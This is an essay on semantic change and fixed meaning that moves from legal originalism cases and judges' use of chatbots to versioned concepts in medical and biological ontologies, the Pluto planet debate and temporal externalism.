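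Solum defends the fixation thesis as a fact about communication in general, arguing that writers can rely only on the word meanings and context of their own time. The US Constitution promises to protect each state against "domestic Violence". A modern reader may think of abuse within a couple, but in the 1780s the phrase meant riots and uprisings inside a state. Reading the clause as a rule about such abuse is a mistake about language, even if the rule would be a good one.

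The fixation thesis does not require anyone to obey the original meaning. Solum imagines an eighteenth-century recipe in which "kale" meant radishes. A cook who learns this can still use kale, but is no longer following the recipe. Originalists therefore need separate arguments for the constraint principle.

Originalists argue that people need notice of what a law requires, which is harder to give if its meaning can change without a vote. They also argue that a later sense lacks democratic authority, because legislators voted only for the sense the text had at the time. Their third argument is that a fixed meaning stops judges from reading their own preferences into old words.

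The argument from notice is weak when a word's meaning has changed a lot. Most people read the words of an old law in their present sense, so a court that follows a sense found only in old dictionaries may surprise them.

### A truck driver and the language of 1925

The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 generally requires courts to enforce agreements to settle disputes through a private arbitrator. It exempts the "contracts of employment" of seamen, railway employees and other workers in interstate commerce. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for a company called New Prime under contracts that described him as an independent contractor. When he sued over his wages, the company asked the court to order arbitration and argued that only an employee has a contract of employment.

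In *New Prime, Inc. v. Oliveira*, Justice Gorsuch (2019) concluded for a unanimous US Supreme Court that when Congress passed the Federal Arbitration Act in 1925, "contract of employment" usually meant any agreement to perform work. Many lawyers would now read the phrase as covering only employees. Dictionaries of the period treated "employment" more or less as a synonym for "work", and courts and legislatures had used "contract of employment" for agreements with lawyers and other independent contractors. Congress had also written "workers" in the same clause, where "employees" would have been the natural word if it had meant only employees. Oliveira's contract was therefore exempt from the Act, which gave courts no power to send him to arbitration.

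Gorsuch gave two reasons for following the 1925 sense. Judges who put new meanings into old laws would risk amending them without the procedure the Constitution requires, and they might upset the expectations of people who had relied on the settled meaning. The second reason is less convincing here, because New Prime wrote its contracts long after the word had narrowed and could claim to have relied on the present sense.

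The decision is some evidence that original meaning can constrain judges. According to SCOTUSblog, the court rejected a claim for arbitration for the first time in more than a dozen such cases.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg agreed with the result but added that Congress can also write laws for changing circumstances (her opinion is reproduced with the decision on FindLaw). Her example was the Sherman Act, the 1890 antitrust law, in which Congress intended "restraint of trade" to have "changing content" and left courts to develop it.

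### New things under old words

A law with a fixed meaning can still apply to things that did not exist when legislators passed it. The US Supreme Court discussed this in *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), a case about a 1937 law that taxes railway workers on "any form of money remuneration". Some railways had begun to pay employees partly in stock options, and the government wanted to tax these too.

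As Courthouse News reported, the court ruled 5–4 that stock options are not taxable under this law. The majority concluded that "money" in 1937 meant a medium of exchange, something people use to pay for groceries or rent. It noted that Congress had taxed "all remuneration" in a companion law for other industries, so the narrower phrase was probably deliberate.

Justice Stephen Breyer objected that this could trap the law in a "monetary time warp". The majority replied that a medium of exchange can take new forms. Electronic transfers of pay may have been uncommon in 1937, but they count as money under the 1937 meaning. The intension of "money" stayed the same while its extension grew. Similarly, a 1950 park rule banning vehicles can apply to electric scooters if "vehicle" in 1950 meant any machine that carries people or goods.

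The original intension is hard to state at the right breadth. In 1931 the Supreme Court considered whether a 1919 law against transporting stolen motor vehicles applied to a stolen aeroplane. The law covered "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes accepted that "vehicle" could be stretched to include an aeroplane, but he thought that in everyday speech the word called up a picture of something moving on land. Aeroplanes were well known in 1919, and Congress had not mentioned them. He ruled that the law did not apply.

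Choosing the right year does not always settle the meaning. Breyer found a second definition of "money" in 1930s dictionaries that covered any property people can convert into money. About half of the employees in the case had the company's agents buy the shares, sell them at once and pay the profit into the employees' bank accounts. Both sides relied on the language of the 1930s but chose different senses of "money", as biologists do with "gene".

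### Canada's living tree

Canada's constitution of 1867 allowed the Governor General to appoint "qualified persons" to the Senate. In 1928 the Supreme Court of Canada unanimously held that women were not eligible. Five women from Alberta appealed to the Privy Council in London, which was then Canada's highest court. In *Henrietta Muir Edwards and others v The Attorney General of Canada* (1929), the Privy Council ruled that women could be senators and called the constitution "a living tree capable of growth and expansion within its natural limits".

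The judges thought it wrong to apply rules from other centuries, and from countries at other stages of development, to modern Canada without question. A constitution has to serve a country for a long time and is usually hard to amend, so a narrow reading of it can do more harm than a narrow reading of an ordinary law. Sharpe writes in *The Persons Case and the Living Tree Theory of Constitutional Interpretation* that Lord Sankey's judgment departed from a long line of cases. Honickman (2019) notes in *The Original Living Tree* that the Supreme Court of Canada later called the living tree "one of the most fundamental principles" of Canadian constitutional interpretation.

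But the decision may not have required a new meaning of "person". The Privy Council stated that the word's original meaning would undoubtedly include both sexes. The common law barred women from public office in 1867, so excluding them did not require denying that they were persons. An originalist could therefore accept the decision as a new application of an unchanged word. An originalist who asked whom readers in 1867 would have expected to see in the Senate would probably reject it.

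### Europe's living instrument

In 1972 a court on the Isle of Man sentenced Anthony Tyrer, aged 15, to three strokes of the birch for assault. The European Convention on Human Rights, signed in 1950, forbids "degrading" punishment. In *Tyrer v. The United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the birching was degrading. humanrights.is' *Corporal Punishment* quotes the judges' description of the Convention as "a living instrument" that courts must interpret "in the light of present-day conditions". The judges gave weight to the standards for punishing offenders that European countries had come to share.

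The main objection is that judges who update a text can overrule voters without any new agreement. In 1977 the island's parliament voted 31 to 1 to keep birching for violent crimes. A petition to keep it had about 31,000 signatures, on an island with some 45,000 voters.

A defender can reply that human rights treaties are supposed to protect individuals from majorities. The governments also chose a general word, "degrading", when they could have listed the punishments they wanted to forbid. If the word still means what it meant in 1950, the court may have corrected a belief about which punishments degrade people, much as astronomers corrected a belief about Mercury.

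Solum describes a similar argument, inspired by the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, about the US Constitution's ban on "cruel and unusual punishments". On this argument, the ban uses the general concept of cruelty without specifying a theory of what is cruel. Solum presents this as a possible challenge to the fixation thesis, but it can also fit the thesis if the fixed meaning is the general concept. The disagreement is then over whether judges or legislators should decide what is cruel or degrading today. The reply to the voters' objection therefore works only if the treaty gave that decision to judges.

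### A treaty about a river

The International Court of Justice set out a more exact rule in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2009). The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, but an 1858 treaty gives Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of it "con objetos de comercio", which the court translated as "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that "comercio" in 1858 covered only trade in goods, which would exclude Costa Rica's tourist boats.

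The court applied the present sense, which includes carrying paying passengers. It stated a general presumption with two conditions:

- the parties used a generic term, so they must have known that its meaning was likely to change, and
- they made the treaty for a very long or indefinite period.

If both conditions hold, courts should presume that the parties intended the meaning to evolve. "Comercio" meets the first condition because it is a generic term, and a perpetual right meets the second because it has no end date. A five-year treaty that allowed boats carrying only coffee and sugar would meet neither.

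The court said its rule respected what the parties had intended in 1858. Ginsburg's point about the Sherman Act has the same basis, and an originalist could accept both. The evidence for that intention is weak, since the court presumed that the negotiators had expected the meaning of "comercio" to change, without showing that they had thought about it. Judge Leonid Skotnikov agreed that tourist boats were allowed but relied on the two countries' later conduct. Costa Rican operators had carried tourists on the river for at least a decade, and Nicaragua had let them.

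### When history gives no single answer

Critics of originalism argue that the original meaning is often too indefinite to decide a case. *The Chimerical Concept of Original Public Meaning* accepts a minimal core of original meaning, such as the rule that each state has two senators. But people in the founding period often disagreed about what a provision meant. In those cases, the article argues, no single richer meaning existed as a historical fact, so judges cannot discover one.

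Solum can accept much of this, because the fixation thesis does not require the fixed content to be precise. Many originalists separate *interpretation*, discovering what a text communicates, from *construction*, deciding its legal effect. When the original meaning does not settle a case, judges need some further rule, such as deferring to elected officials. This reply answers the objection to fixation but weakens the claim that original meaning constrains judges. If the original meaning leaves most disputed cases unsettled, it constrains judges mainly in the easy ones.

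*The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods* (2020) rejects the thesis itself. It opens with the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer's remark that law becomes concrete only in its applications. Solum also thinks applications change with the facts, but he distinguishes them from what the text communicates. Holmes's trouble with the aeroplane suggests the two are sometimes hard to separate.

### Counting old uses

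Judges usually look for original meanings in old dictionaries, as both sides did in *Wisconsin Central*. A dictionary shows which senses were available, but seldom which one a particular author meant. *Corpus linguistics* provides more evidence through searches of large collections of texts for every use of a word or phrase. In 2018 the linguist Dennis Baron searched two such collections for "bear arms", a phrase in the US Constitution's Second Amendment. He found about 1,500 uses from the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and all but a handful referred to war, soldiering or other organised armed action. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2008 that the amendment protects an individual's right to have a gun for self-defence.

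A defender of that ruling can reply that how often a word is used in a particular sense does not determine what it means. Writers may have mentioned soldiers more often than hunters because wars were more newsworthy. Similarly, we cannot tell from a collection of texts from 1950 whether "vehicle" covered electric scooters, because the texts would not mention them.

In a 2020 study, the legal scholar Kevin Tobia tested how well dictionary definitions and corpus examples match ordinary judgements. He asked some people directly whether various objects were vehicles, and gave others only a dictionary definition or examples from a corpus to judge by. People given the definition tended to include more objects than those who judged directly, and people given the corpus examples tended to include fewer. Neither method could reliably replace asking competent speakers, which is impossible for the English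 of 1789.

Solum (2019) refers to his proposal to combine corpus searches with wide reading of texts from the period and records of how people drafted and debated the text. Courts may also be the wrong bodies for some of this work. Blocher and Garrett (2024) want trial courts and Congress to play a larger part in finding historical facts.

### Judges who ask chatbots

Some judges have begun to consult language models. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a girl had hurt herself on a ground-level trampoline that a landscaper had installed. His insurer refused to defend him in court, partly because it did not consider the installation "landscaping". A federal appeals court decided the case on another ground, but Judge Kevin Newsom added an opinion describing how he had asked ChatGPT and Google's Bard whether such work was landscaping. Both answers were yes. Newsom suggested that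 models trained on huge amounts of everyday writing could be useful evidence of ordinary meaning, alongside dictionaries.

Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked three chatbots ten times each what "physically restrained" ordinarily means. The thirty answers varied in wording and length but broadly agreed. This tested whether repeating the question changes the answer, but not whether rewording it does.

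Two studies from 2025 tested how rewording a question affects a model's answer. The legal scholar Jonathan Choi found that models' judgements about legal texts depended heavily on how he phrased the question, which model he used and how he converted its output into an answer. Abhishek Purushothama and colleagues found that changing the format of a question could reverse a model's conclusion. The models' answers also correlated only weakly to moderately with people's judgements. A judge who asks a model a question in only one wording could therefore mistake an effect of the wording for evidence about the law.

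Newer models may be more consistent, but a consistent answer can still be wrong for an old text. Newsom was asking about present usage, but models tend to apply present-day assumptions to old texts too. A model asked about "contracts of employment" without a date might therefore exclude Oliveira's contract every time.

### From laws to questions

Solum's thesis covers all communication, so it applies to questions that users type into an AI system. A question's content is fixed when the user asks it, so the present sense is usually the right starting point. If a user asks whether independent contractors have contracts of employment, the usual answer today is no. But if the user asks whether the 1925 Act exempts an independent contractor who drives trucks between states, the system should use the 1925 sense, and the answer is yes.

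The second question is about what a text with legal authority requires, so the default sense depends on that text's purpose and authority, and need not be the original one. If someone asks whether the 1858 treaty allows Costa Rican tourist boats on the San Juan, the answer should use the present sense of "comercio", because the court with authority over the dispute read it that way.

Most of the arguments for the constraint principle do not apply to the user's own words. No legislature voted for the wording of a question, other people do not have to obey the answer, and a user who meant something else can ask again. An AI can also give a separate answer for each sense, whereas a court has to give one judgment that binds both sides. The argument from notice partly applies, because a user can safely rely on an answer only if they know which sense it follows.

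## Recording which version of a concept is meant

An AI needs a way to record a term's different senses before it can state which one its answer follows. People who maintain large databases have had to find a way to do this, because when a label's definition changes while the database is still in use, old and new records get mixed under that label.

Many of these databases are *knowledge graphs*, which store facts as links between identifiers, such as a link labelled "orbits" from the identifier for Pluto to the one for the Sun. In computing, an *ontology* is a formal list of the concepts in a field, with definitions and relations such as "is a kind of". Identifiers separate words that look alike, such as Mercury the planet and mercury the metal, but not the meanings that one concept has had at different times. If a hospital gave hypertension the code H1 in 2010 and kept that code after adopting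 the 2017 guideline, "H1" would be as ambiguous as the word "hypertension".

### Codes that keep their meaning

*Desiderata for Controlled Medical Vocabularies in the Twenty-First Century* (Cimino, 1998) proposed a rule, *concept permanence*, that would prevent this. Once a vocabulary contains a concept, the concept's meaning must stay the same. Editors may rename the concept or mark it inactive, but may not delete it or reuse its code.

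Editors of a vocabulary can safely rename a concept if its meaning stays the same. For example, when they add "percutaneous pacemaker", they can rename the old concept "pacemaker" as "implantable pacemaker". But they cannot rename "non-A-non-B hepatitis" as "hepatitis C". Doctors used the old name for viral hepatitis that was neither type A nor type B, and a patient who received that diagnosis in 1980 may not have had hepatitis C, so the old code has to stay even if nobody uses it for new patients.

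Cimino also rejects catch-all terms. Suppose a vocabulary lists hepatitis A, hepatitis B and "viral hepatitis, not elsewhere classified". When editors add hepatitis C, the catch-all category shrinks, although its entry is unchanged. "Non-A-non-B hepatitis" doesn't have this problem, because its exclusions are in its name.

The eleventh edition of the International Classification of Diseases also has permanent identifiers, according to *Overview of ICD-11 architecture and structure*. Statisticians still need comparability ratios, because the rules for choosing one cause of death from several conditions can change even when every code keeps its meaning.

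### Links from old codes to new ones

The OBO Foundry, which coordinates ontologies in biology and medicine, has a similar rule. Under its *Principle: Stability of Term Meaning*, editors who want a definition to cover different things must create a new term with a new identifier. New discoveries alone do not require a new term. If a study found 2,000 more phosphoproteins (proteins with a phosphate group attached), the term "phosphoprotein" would stay the same because its definition would still describe the same kind of protein.

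When editors make a term obsolete, they keep its identifier and can add one of two kinds of link. A "replaced by" link gives an exact replacement, which software can apply automatically. A "consider" link gives a possible replacement that a person has to check.

The Gene Ontology, which describes what genes do, uses both. Planteome's *Obsolete Term Information* shows that the term GO:0004647 has a single replacement, GO:0036424. In an example from INCATools, a software project for working with ontologies, the term "ribosomal chaperone activity" has three candidate replacements. Editors withdrew it because it referred to both a class of gene products and a biological process, so someone has to check which candidate fits each old record.

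SNOMED CT, a vocabulary for patient records, makes finer distinctions. The table gives five of the links in SNOMED International's *Historical Association Reference Sets*.

| Link | When editors use it | How to convert an old record |
|---|---|---|
| SAME AS | The old code duplicates a current one | Use the current code |
| REPLACED BY | The old code is wrong or obsolete and has one replacement | Use the replacement |
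| POSSIBLY EQUIVALENT TO | The old code is ambiguous | Choose among the possible meanings |
| POSSIBLY REPLACED BY | The old code is outdated and has several possible replacements | Choose among the replacements |
| PARTIALLY EQUIVALENT TO | It takes several current codes to express the old one | Use all of them together |

Uncertainty carries over from one link to the next. According to SNOMED International's *SAME_AS*, if A is the same as B, and B is possibly equivalent to C or D, then one can conclude only that A is possibly equivalent to C or D.

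Ignoring the uncertainty can add information that nobody recorded. SNOMED International's *POSSIBLY_EQUIVALENT_TO* gives the example of an old code that editors might convert to "inhalational anthrax". The converted records would indicate that the patients had breathed in the bacteria, although none of the old code's names included that detail.

Even REPLACED BY does not guarantee that the meaning is the same. One of SNOMED International's sample entries replaces "Evans and Lloyd-Thomas syndrome" with "Normal variation in position". The replacement may be more medically accurate, but a doctor who recorded the syndrome was not reporting a normal variation. A system that treats records as acts of communication should therefore keep the original code beside the new one.

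Wikidata is also a knowledge graph, and its editors can attach *qualifiers* such as dates to a statement. For example, an editor can record that Pluto was an instance of "planet" from 1930 to 2006 and has been an instance of "dwarf planet" since 2006. Editors can also rank statements as preferred, normal or deprecated. Simple queries return only the highest-ranked statements, so if an editor marks "dwarf planet" as preferred, those queries no longer return "planet".

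These dates have the same form as the dates when a spacecraft entered and left orbit, so they make a new definition look like a change in Pluto. The title of *Pluto is no longer a planet*, from the French space agency CNES, has the same effect. Deprecating the older statement would also be wrong, because the deprecated rank is for errors and outdated findings, and the 1990 textbook was right in its own sense of "planet". It would be better to add a qualifier naming the criterion behind each classification. Pluto would then be a planet by 1990 usage and a dwarf planet by the 2006 resolution, without implying that Pluto changed.

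### One Latin name, several groups of animals

Biologists who classify species have developed this idea furthest. The rules of naming attach each Latin species name to one preserved specimen, called the *type specimen*, but don't determine which other animals belong to the species. One expert can therefore use a name for a larger group than another expert does.

*Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) puts "sec." (*secundum*, Latin for "according to") and the source after a species name. *Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 1993 is the grey mouse lemur as Colin Groves described it in the 1993 edition of *Mammal Species of the World*. *Microcebus murinus* sec. Groves 2005 is a smaller group, because the 2005 edition assigns some of those lemurs to two other species, *M. griseorufus* and *M. myoxinus*.

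A name with its source identifies a *taxonomic concept*. Any two concepts, A and B, stand in exactly one of five relations, and that relation determines what someone can safely do with the records.

| Relation | Is every record of A also a record of B? | Is every record of B also a record of A? |
|---|---|---|
| A equals B | Yes | Yes |
| A is included in B | Yes | No, only some |
| A includes B | No, only some | Yes |
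| A overlaps B | No, only some | No, only some |
| A and B are disjoint | No, none | No, none |

Suppose one museum used the 1993 edition to label its lemurs and has 100 labelled *M. murinus*. Another museum used the 2005 edition and has 60 labelled *M. murinus*, 25 *M. griseorufus* and 15 *M. myoxinus*. How many *M. murinus* do the two museums have in total?

In the 1993 sense, the answer is 200, because the older concept includes all three of the newer ones. In the 2005 sense, 60 certainly count and 40 certainly do not. Each of the first museum's 100 could belong to any of the three species, so the total is between 60 and 160. A database that matches only names would report 160, which is wrong in the 1993 sense and the highest possible figure in the 2005 sense. Other information, such as where each animal was caught, might narrow the range.

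Franz and colleagues compared all the primates in the two editions, from single species up to the whole order. They supplied 402 relations themselves, mostly between species, and a logic program derived the relation for each of the 153,111 possible pairs. They looked at 300 pairs of the same rank that shared a name or covered the same group. Only 203 pairs shared a name and also covered the same group. In 62 of the others, the name covered a smaller group in 2005 than in 1993, and in 19 the same group had a different name. In the remaining 16, the name covered a larger group in 2005 or the two groups partly overlapped.

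Some comparisons between versions of a concept depend on whether the concept is a list of members or a condition for membership. The 2005 edition contains 24 species that scientists described mainly from specimens obtained after the 1993 edition. Franz and colleagues place these outside the 1993 concept of primates, so "Primates" sec. Groves 2005 includes "Primates" sec. Groves 1993. They acknowledge that a definition based on shared anatomical traits would make the two concepts equal, since the new lemurs have those traits too. The OBO Foundry's rule about phosphoproteins also supports using a condition for membership. This is the better choice for answering questions, because someone who asked in 1993 whether all primates have fingernails presumably meant to include undiscovered species.

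Comparing entries by hand is slow. Rees, Franz and Sterner (2026), in *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies*, automate it by using type specimens as samples. Lists of species usually give outdated names as synonyms under the current ones, and each outdated name has its own type specimen. A program can therefore find which specimens each list places in each species. If two species from different lists contain the same specimens, the program estimates that they are equal. If one contains all of the other's specimens and more, the program estimates that the first species includes the second.

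Rees and colleagues compared the Mammal Diversity Database with the mammals in the Catalogue of Life. The comparison took under 30 seconds on a laptop. Of the 6,129 pairs of species that shared at least one specimen, 5,175 were equal. In the other 954, one species included the other or the two overlapped.

The Catalogue has a single deer mouse species, *Peromyscus maniculatus*, where the Database has four, and this difference matters for medicine. Writers often name *P. maniculatus* as the main carrier of Sin Nombre virus, which caused a deadly outbreak in the south-western United States in the 1990s. Under the new classification, *P. maniculatus* lives only in the eastern United States, and the deer mice in the outbreak area are *P. sonoriensis*. A system that used the new meaning of *P. maniculatus* to interpret older statements about the virus would place the danger in the wrong part of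 the country. At the end of 2025, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, which collects records of where species occur, had 316,249 records under the name *P. maniculatus*.

The method can detect a split only if both lists contain specimens from the parts that separated. If biologists had invented the name *P. sonoriensis* after the Catalogue's last update, the Catalogue would contain no matching specimen and the program could not relate the two species. Rees and colleagues have not measured how often the estimated relations are correct.

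### Measuring drift between versions of an ontology

In *Concept drift and how to identify it*, Wang, Schlobach and Klein (2011) measure changes in a concept's label, intension and extension. Their main example is the European Union. Its label changed from "European Community", and its intension changed as an economic community became a political union. Its extension grew from six founding states to 25 members in 2006 and 27 in 2010.

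A simple measure of similarity is the number of members two versions share divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. For the 2006 and 2010 members, this gives 25/27, or 0.93. For the founders and the 2010 members, it gives 6/27, or 0.22.

Wang and colleagues offer two ways of following a concept over time. The first assumes that a concept, such as the European Union, remains the same concept throughout, and compares its versions. The second treats every version as a separate concept and links it to the most similar one in the next version. The second method can reveal a split, where a concept's label continues in one successor and its members in another, but it requires many more comparisons. Experts in the field found some of the results useful in three of four case studies, though Wang and colleagues do not consider this a formal evaluation.

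*On the Semantics of Concept Drift* replies that only a change in intension changes a concept's sense. The 2007 enlargement of the European Union supports this view. Two countries joined, which changed the extension of "EU member state" but not the phrase's meaning. *A study of intensional concept drift in trending DBpedia concepts* also concentrates on intension. It uses a program called SemaDrift to examine how changes in popular concepts in DBpedia, a large knowledge graph, relate to trends in Google searches.

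If an ontology stores the cut-off for hypertension as part of the definition, such a program can detect the 2017 redefinition, which methods based on surrounding words would probably miss. But a similarity score is not enough to convert records. The usual lists of planets in 1990 and 2010 have a similarity of 8/9, and the score would be the same if astronomers had removed Mars instead of Pluto.

### A question that names its version

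A user could add a definition's source to a question in the same way. In the Scientist AI design, each statement-variable's name is a sentence, so it can include the source without any change to the design.

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Pluto is a planet (sec. IAU 2006) | Near 0 |
| Pluto is a planet (sec. textbooks of 1990) | Near 1 |
| In 1990, eight planets (sec. IAU 2006) orbited the Sun | Near 1 |
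| In 1990, eight planets (sec. textbooks of 1990) orbited the Sun | Near 0 |

In the last two rows, the source in brackets settles the sense of "planet", which the date alone leaves open.

Developers could also use the relations between versions to test the system. Everyone who has hypertension by the European cut-off of 140/90 also has it by the American cut-off of 130/80. The probability the system assigns to a patient having hypertension by the European cut-off must therefore never be higher than the probability it assigns by the American one. Developers could check thousands of answers for violations of this rule without knowing any patient's true blood pressure.

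"Sec." requires only a source, and biologists do not have to follow Groves. For everyday words, most of which have no committee to define them, the source could be a dictionary or the newspapers of a particular decade. A concept taken from newspapers would have less definite boundaries, because nobody wrote them down. Sample objects could still help, as type specimens do for species. If newspapers from two decades apply "vehicle" to different objects on the same list, the word has at least two versions.

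Finding out which version an old text follows is harder. In November 2015 the Global Biodiversity Information Facility had about 540 lemur records under the name *M. murinus*, dating from 1883 to 2011. To show how their queries would work, Franz and colleagues had to assume that each record cited the 1993 or the 2005 edition, but an identification made in 1883 predates both. For records like these, the system would have to estimate the probability of each version from the date and context, as it would for a textbook that says "Pluto is a planet".

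There could also be too many versions to manage. If a sentence contains five important words with three versions each, it has 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 possible readings. The primate example suggests that this problem is less serious than it looks. Of the 153,111 pairs of concepts, 149,077 were disjoint, and the program derived nearly all the relations from a few hundred. A system can also combine readings that give the same answer. But it needs a strict rule for creating versions, such as the OBO Foundry's. Otherwise it could treat the old, incorrect figure for Mercury's rotation as correct by inventing a new version of "day".

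The words in a definition can also change meaning. A reader in 2100 might understand "cleared the neighbourhood" differently from the astronomers who voted for it, and a definition of "neighbourhood" would contain further words that could drift. A meaning holist would expect the problem to spread through the whole language. But for most questions, the system can stop defining terms once the remaining doubt no longer affects the answer. Pluto makes up so little of the Kuiper Belt's mass that it has not cleared its neighbourhood on any reasonable reading.

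Examples can help fix a meaning where definitions fall short. The IAU's resolution names the eight planets in a footnote, and a type specimen in a museum remains the same animal however people later use the words on its label. A term such as "degrading" has no such specimen, and people may disagree about its examples as much as about its definition. Naming the 1950 Convention as the source would not settle whether birching was degrading as the word was understood in 1950.

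## Answering now when a term may be redefined later

A label such as "sec. IAU 2006" works only for a definition that already exists. A user who asks "Will Pluto be a planet in 2035?" may mean whatever definition astronomers will be using by then, which nobody can cite yet.

### The campaign of 2026

On 28 April 2026, NASA head Jared Isaacman told the US Senate's appropriations committee that he was "very much in the camp of 'make Pluto a planet again'", after Senator Jerry Moran raised the subject (BGR, *NASA Chief Jared Isaacman Is Fighting To Make Pluto A Planet Again*). He added that NASA was working on papers that he hoped would persuade scientists to reopen the question and restore the credit due to Clyde Tombaugh, who discovered Pluto. Wong notes that Isaacman was there to defend a budget that would cut NASA's science funding by 46% (*Pluto isn’t a planet for the same reason whales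 aren’t fish*, 2026).

Elon Musk has called for President Trump to make Pluto a planet by executive order, according to Down To Earth (2026). Mediafax's *Șeful NASA îi cere lui Trump ca Pluto să fie din nou* points out that a US president has no authority over the matter, although an order could presumably change what NASA's publications call Pluto.

The arguments resurfaced in August, on the twentieth anniversary of the vote. The planetary scientist Paul Byrne told Cooper (2026), in *It's been 20 years since Pluto lost planet status*, that Pluto is a planet and so are Ceres, Eris and several similar bodies. He isn't worried about having too many planets, and told the Taipei Times (2026) that he has never heard a child complain about there being 1,025 species of Pokémon.

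Mike Brown replies that anyone who drops the condition about orbits has to be consistent. By his count, dropping it would add between 29 and 219 planets: the Moon, one asteroid, 17 moons of other planets and between 10 and 200 bodies in the Kuiper Belt. He discovered seven of them himself, so the change would make him the most prolific discoverer of planets in history, but he would rather keep the Moon, and so Pluto, off the list.

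Brown is right that a definition which excludes the Moon has to take account of what a body orbits, but someone can consistently accept that a planet must orbit the Sun without accepting that it must clear its neighbourhood. According to Smithsonian Magazine, a draft definition from August 2006 would have given the Solar System 12 planets by adding Ceres, Eris and Pluto's moon Charon to the usual nine, but not the Moon.

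Philip Metzger argues, according to Aktuálně.cz's *V Praze ho vyškrtli ze seznamu planet*, that the Earth would fail that last condition at Pluto's distance from the Sun. It would pass by Margot's 2015 formula, with a Π of 807/62.5, or about 13, so his objection works only against a stricter reading of the IAU's wording. According to a 2026 column in Scientific American, the Sun destroys small debris in Mercury's orbit in about four million years, whereas Mercury would need about seven million to clear it away, so the Sun may have cleared Mercury's neighbourhood.

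If the IAU responded to such criticism, it might well adopt a more exact rule that still excludes Pluto, such as one that Margot's group proposed in 2024. A new definition is therefore more likely than Pluto becoming a planet again.

### Two answers and a sum

Under the current definition of "planet", the probability that Pluto will be a planet in 2035 is near 0, because it would need more than a trillion years to clear its orbit.

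In the sense of 2035, the answer depends on what astronomers decide. The IAU holds a General Assembly every three years, so it should meet in 2027, 2030 and 2033. If each meeting had a 2.7% chance of readmitting Pluto, the chance that at least one of them did so would be 1 − 0.973³, or about 8%. (These figures are invented, and the calculation ignores the possibility that a later meeting reverses an earlier one.)

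The general rule is to add up over the definitions that might be in force. Let *D*<sub>*k*</sub> stand for the event that definition *k* is in force at the time in question. Then

*P*(*x* will be an *F*) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *P*(*D*<sub>*k*</sub>) × *P*(*x* meets definition *k* | *D*<sub>*k*</sub>).

The second factor is conditional because a new definition can change the things it classifies. If doctors lowered the cut-off for hypertension again, more people would take medication and their blood pressure would fall.

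Here is the sum for Pluto, with invented probabilities. The figure of 150 planets comes from a December 2025 study that BGR mentions.

| Definition in force in 2035 | Probability | Does Pluto meet it? | Number of planets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2006 definition | 0.80 | No | 8 |
| A more exact rule about orbits or mass | 0.12 | No | 8 |
| Round bodies, including moons | 0.05 | Yes | 150 |
| The 2006 draft | 0.03 | Yes | 12 |

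The last two rows give Pluto its 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08. The Moon gets 0.05, and Mars gets 1.

This is the right number for someone whose plans depend on the label. A publisher deciding whether to print posters of the eight planets to sell in 2035 should use it. So should an insurer that has promised to pay for treating anyone doctors class as having hypertension that year.

The 8% for Pluto is the wrong number for someone who wants to know about Pluto, because the doubt is about a future vote. A better telescope couldn't reduce that doubt, as it could if the 8% were the chance that a newly found body is heavy enough to be a planet, where the doubt is about the body itself.

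Averaging across possible definitions can produce a number that none of them gives. On the table's figures, the expected number of planets in 2035 is 0.92 × 8 + 0.05 × 150 + 0.03 × 12, or about 15, but every definition in the table gives 8, 12 or 150. Errors can also arise when a system combines answers about different objects. Pluto and Eris each have an 8% chance of becoming planets, and a system that treated the two as independent would put the chance that both do at 0.6%. The correct figure is 8%, because the same definitions admit both.

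### Could the future settle what we mean today?

So far, the 2035 definition has mattered only for questions about 2035. According to *temporal externalism*, later use can also help determine what a word means now.

*We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards* (Jackman, 1999) supports the view with Wilson's islanders and a real case. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the term "Grant's zebra" for a zebra found in Kenya. A few years later, they named a different-looking animal from what is now Zimbabwe "Chapman's zebra". They learned only afterwards that the two interbreed near the Zambezi river and belong to one species. If they had explored the Zambezi first, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species.

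The zebras in Kenya have striped feet and those in Zimbabwe don't. The sentence "Grant's zebra has striped feet", written in 1820, is therefore true given what the naturalists did later, and would have been false if they had travelled by another route. They wouldn't have thought they were changing the meaning of the name in either case.

Jackman's argument addresses people who accept the causal theory of reference and so already let past usage help determine what a speaker means. Jackman thinks it would be arbitrary to count only usage up to the moment of speaking, since today's speakers belong to the same continuing practice as tomorrow's.

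Jackman holds that a later meaning applies to earlier uses of a term only if it was already open to the earlier speakers. A meaning is open if it preserves enough of their firmly held beliefs and uses, and no rival preserves many more. "Girl" once covered boys as well, and its narrowing did not make the earlier uses mistaken. When several meanings are open, Jackman calls the term *unsettled*. On Field's account, some sentences containing such a term are neither true nor false, but Jackman allows that they may turn out to have been true all along.

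Tanesini (2014), in *Temporal externalism*, distinguishes two versions of temporal externalism. In the first, a word's meaning comes from its whole pattern of use, past and future. In the second, it comes from norms for how people should use the word, which a community may establish later and apply to what people said before. She thinks the first version faces severe objections and defends the second. Ball (2024), in *Definition and dispute*, similarly holds that arguing over a definition can help determine a word's meaning without changing that meaning.

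The obvious objection to temporal externalism is that the future cannot settle what somebody has already said. *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice* (Jackman, 2005) quotes a sharper version from the philosopher Jessica Brown. Suppose linguists in 1820 had a good theory of how words change, and it predicted that people would soon apply "Grant's zebra" to several different-looking animals. If temporal externalism were true, that prediction would be strong evidence against the claim that Grant's zebra has striped feet. But any naturalist would have taken it instead as a forecast that the name's meaning would change.

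Jackman answers by distinguishing two reasons usage changes. "Zipper" went from a brand name to a general word because people forgot it was a brand, and they learned nothing about fasteners from the change. He calls such changes *pragmatic*, and nobody has to defer to them. Other changes are *epistemic*, because people make them for reasons that bear on what is true. If he could see that biochemists three years from now no longer called some substance a protein, he would suspect it had never been one. He argues that temporal externalism covers only epistemic changes, while a linguist's forecast would nearly always concern pragmatic ones.

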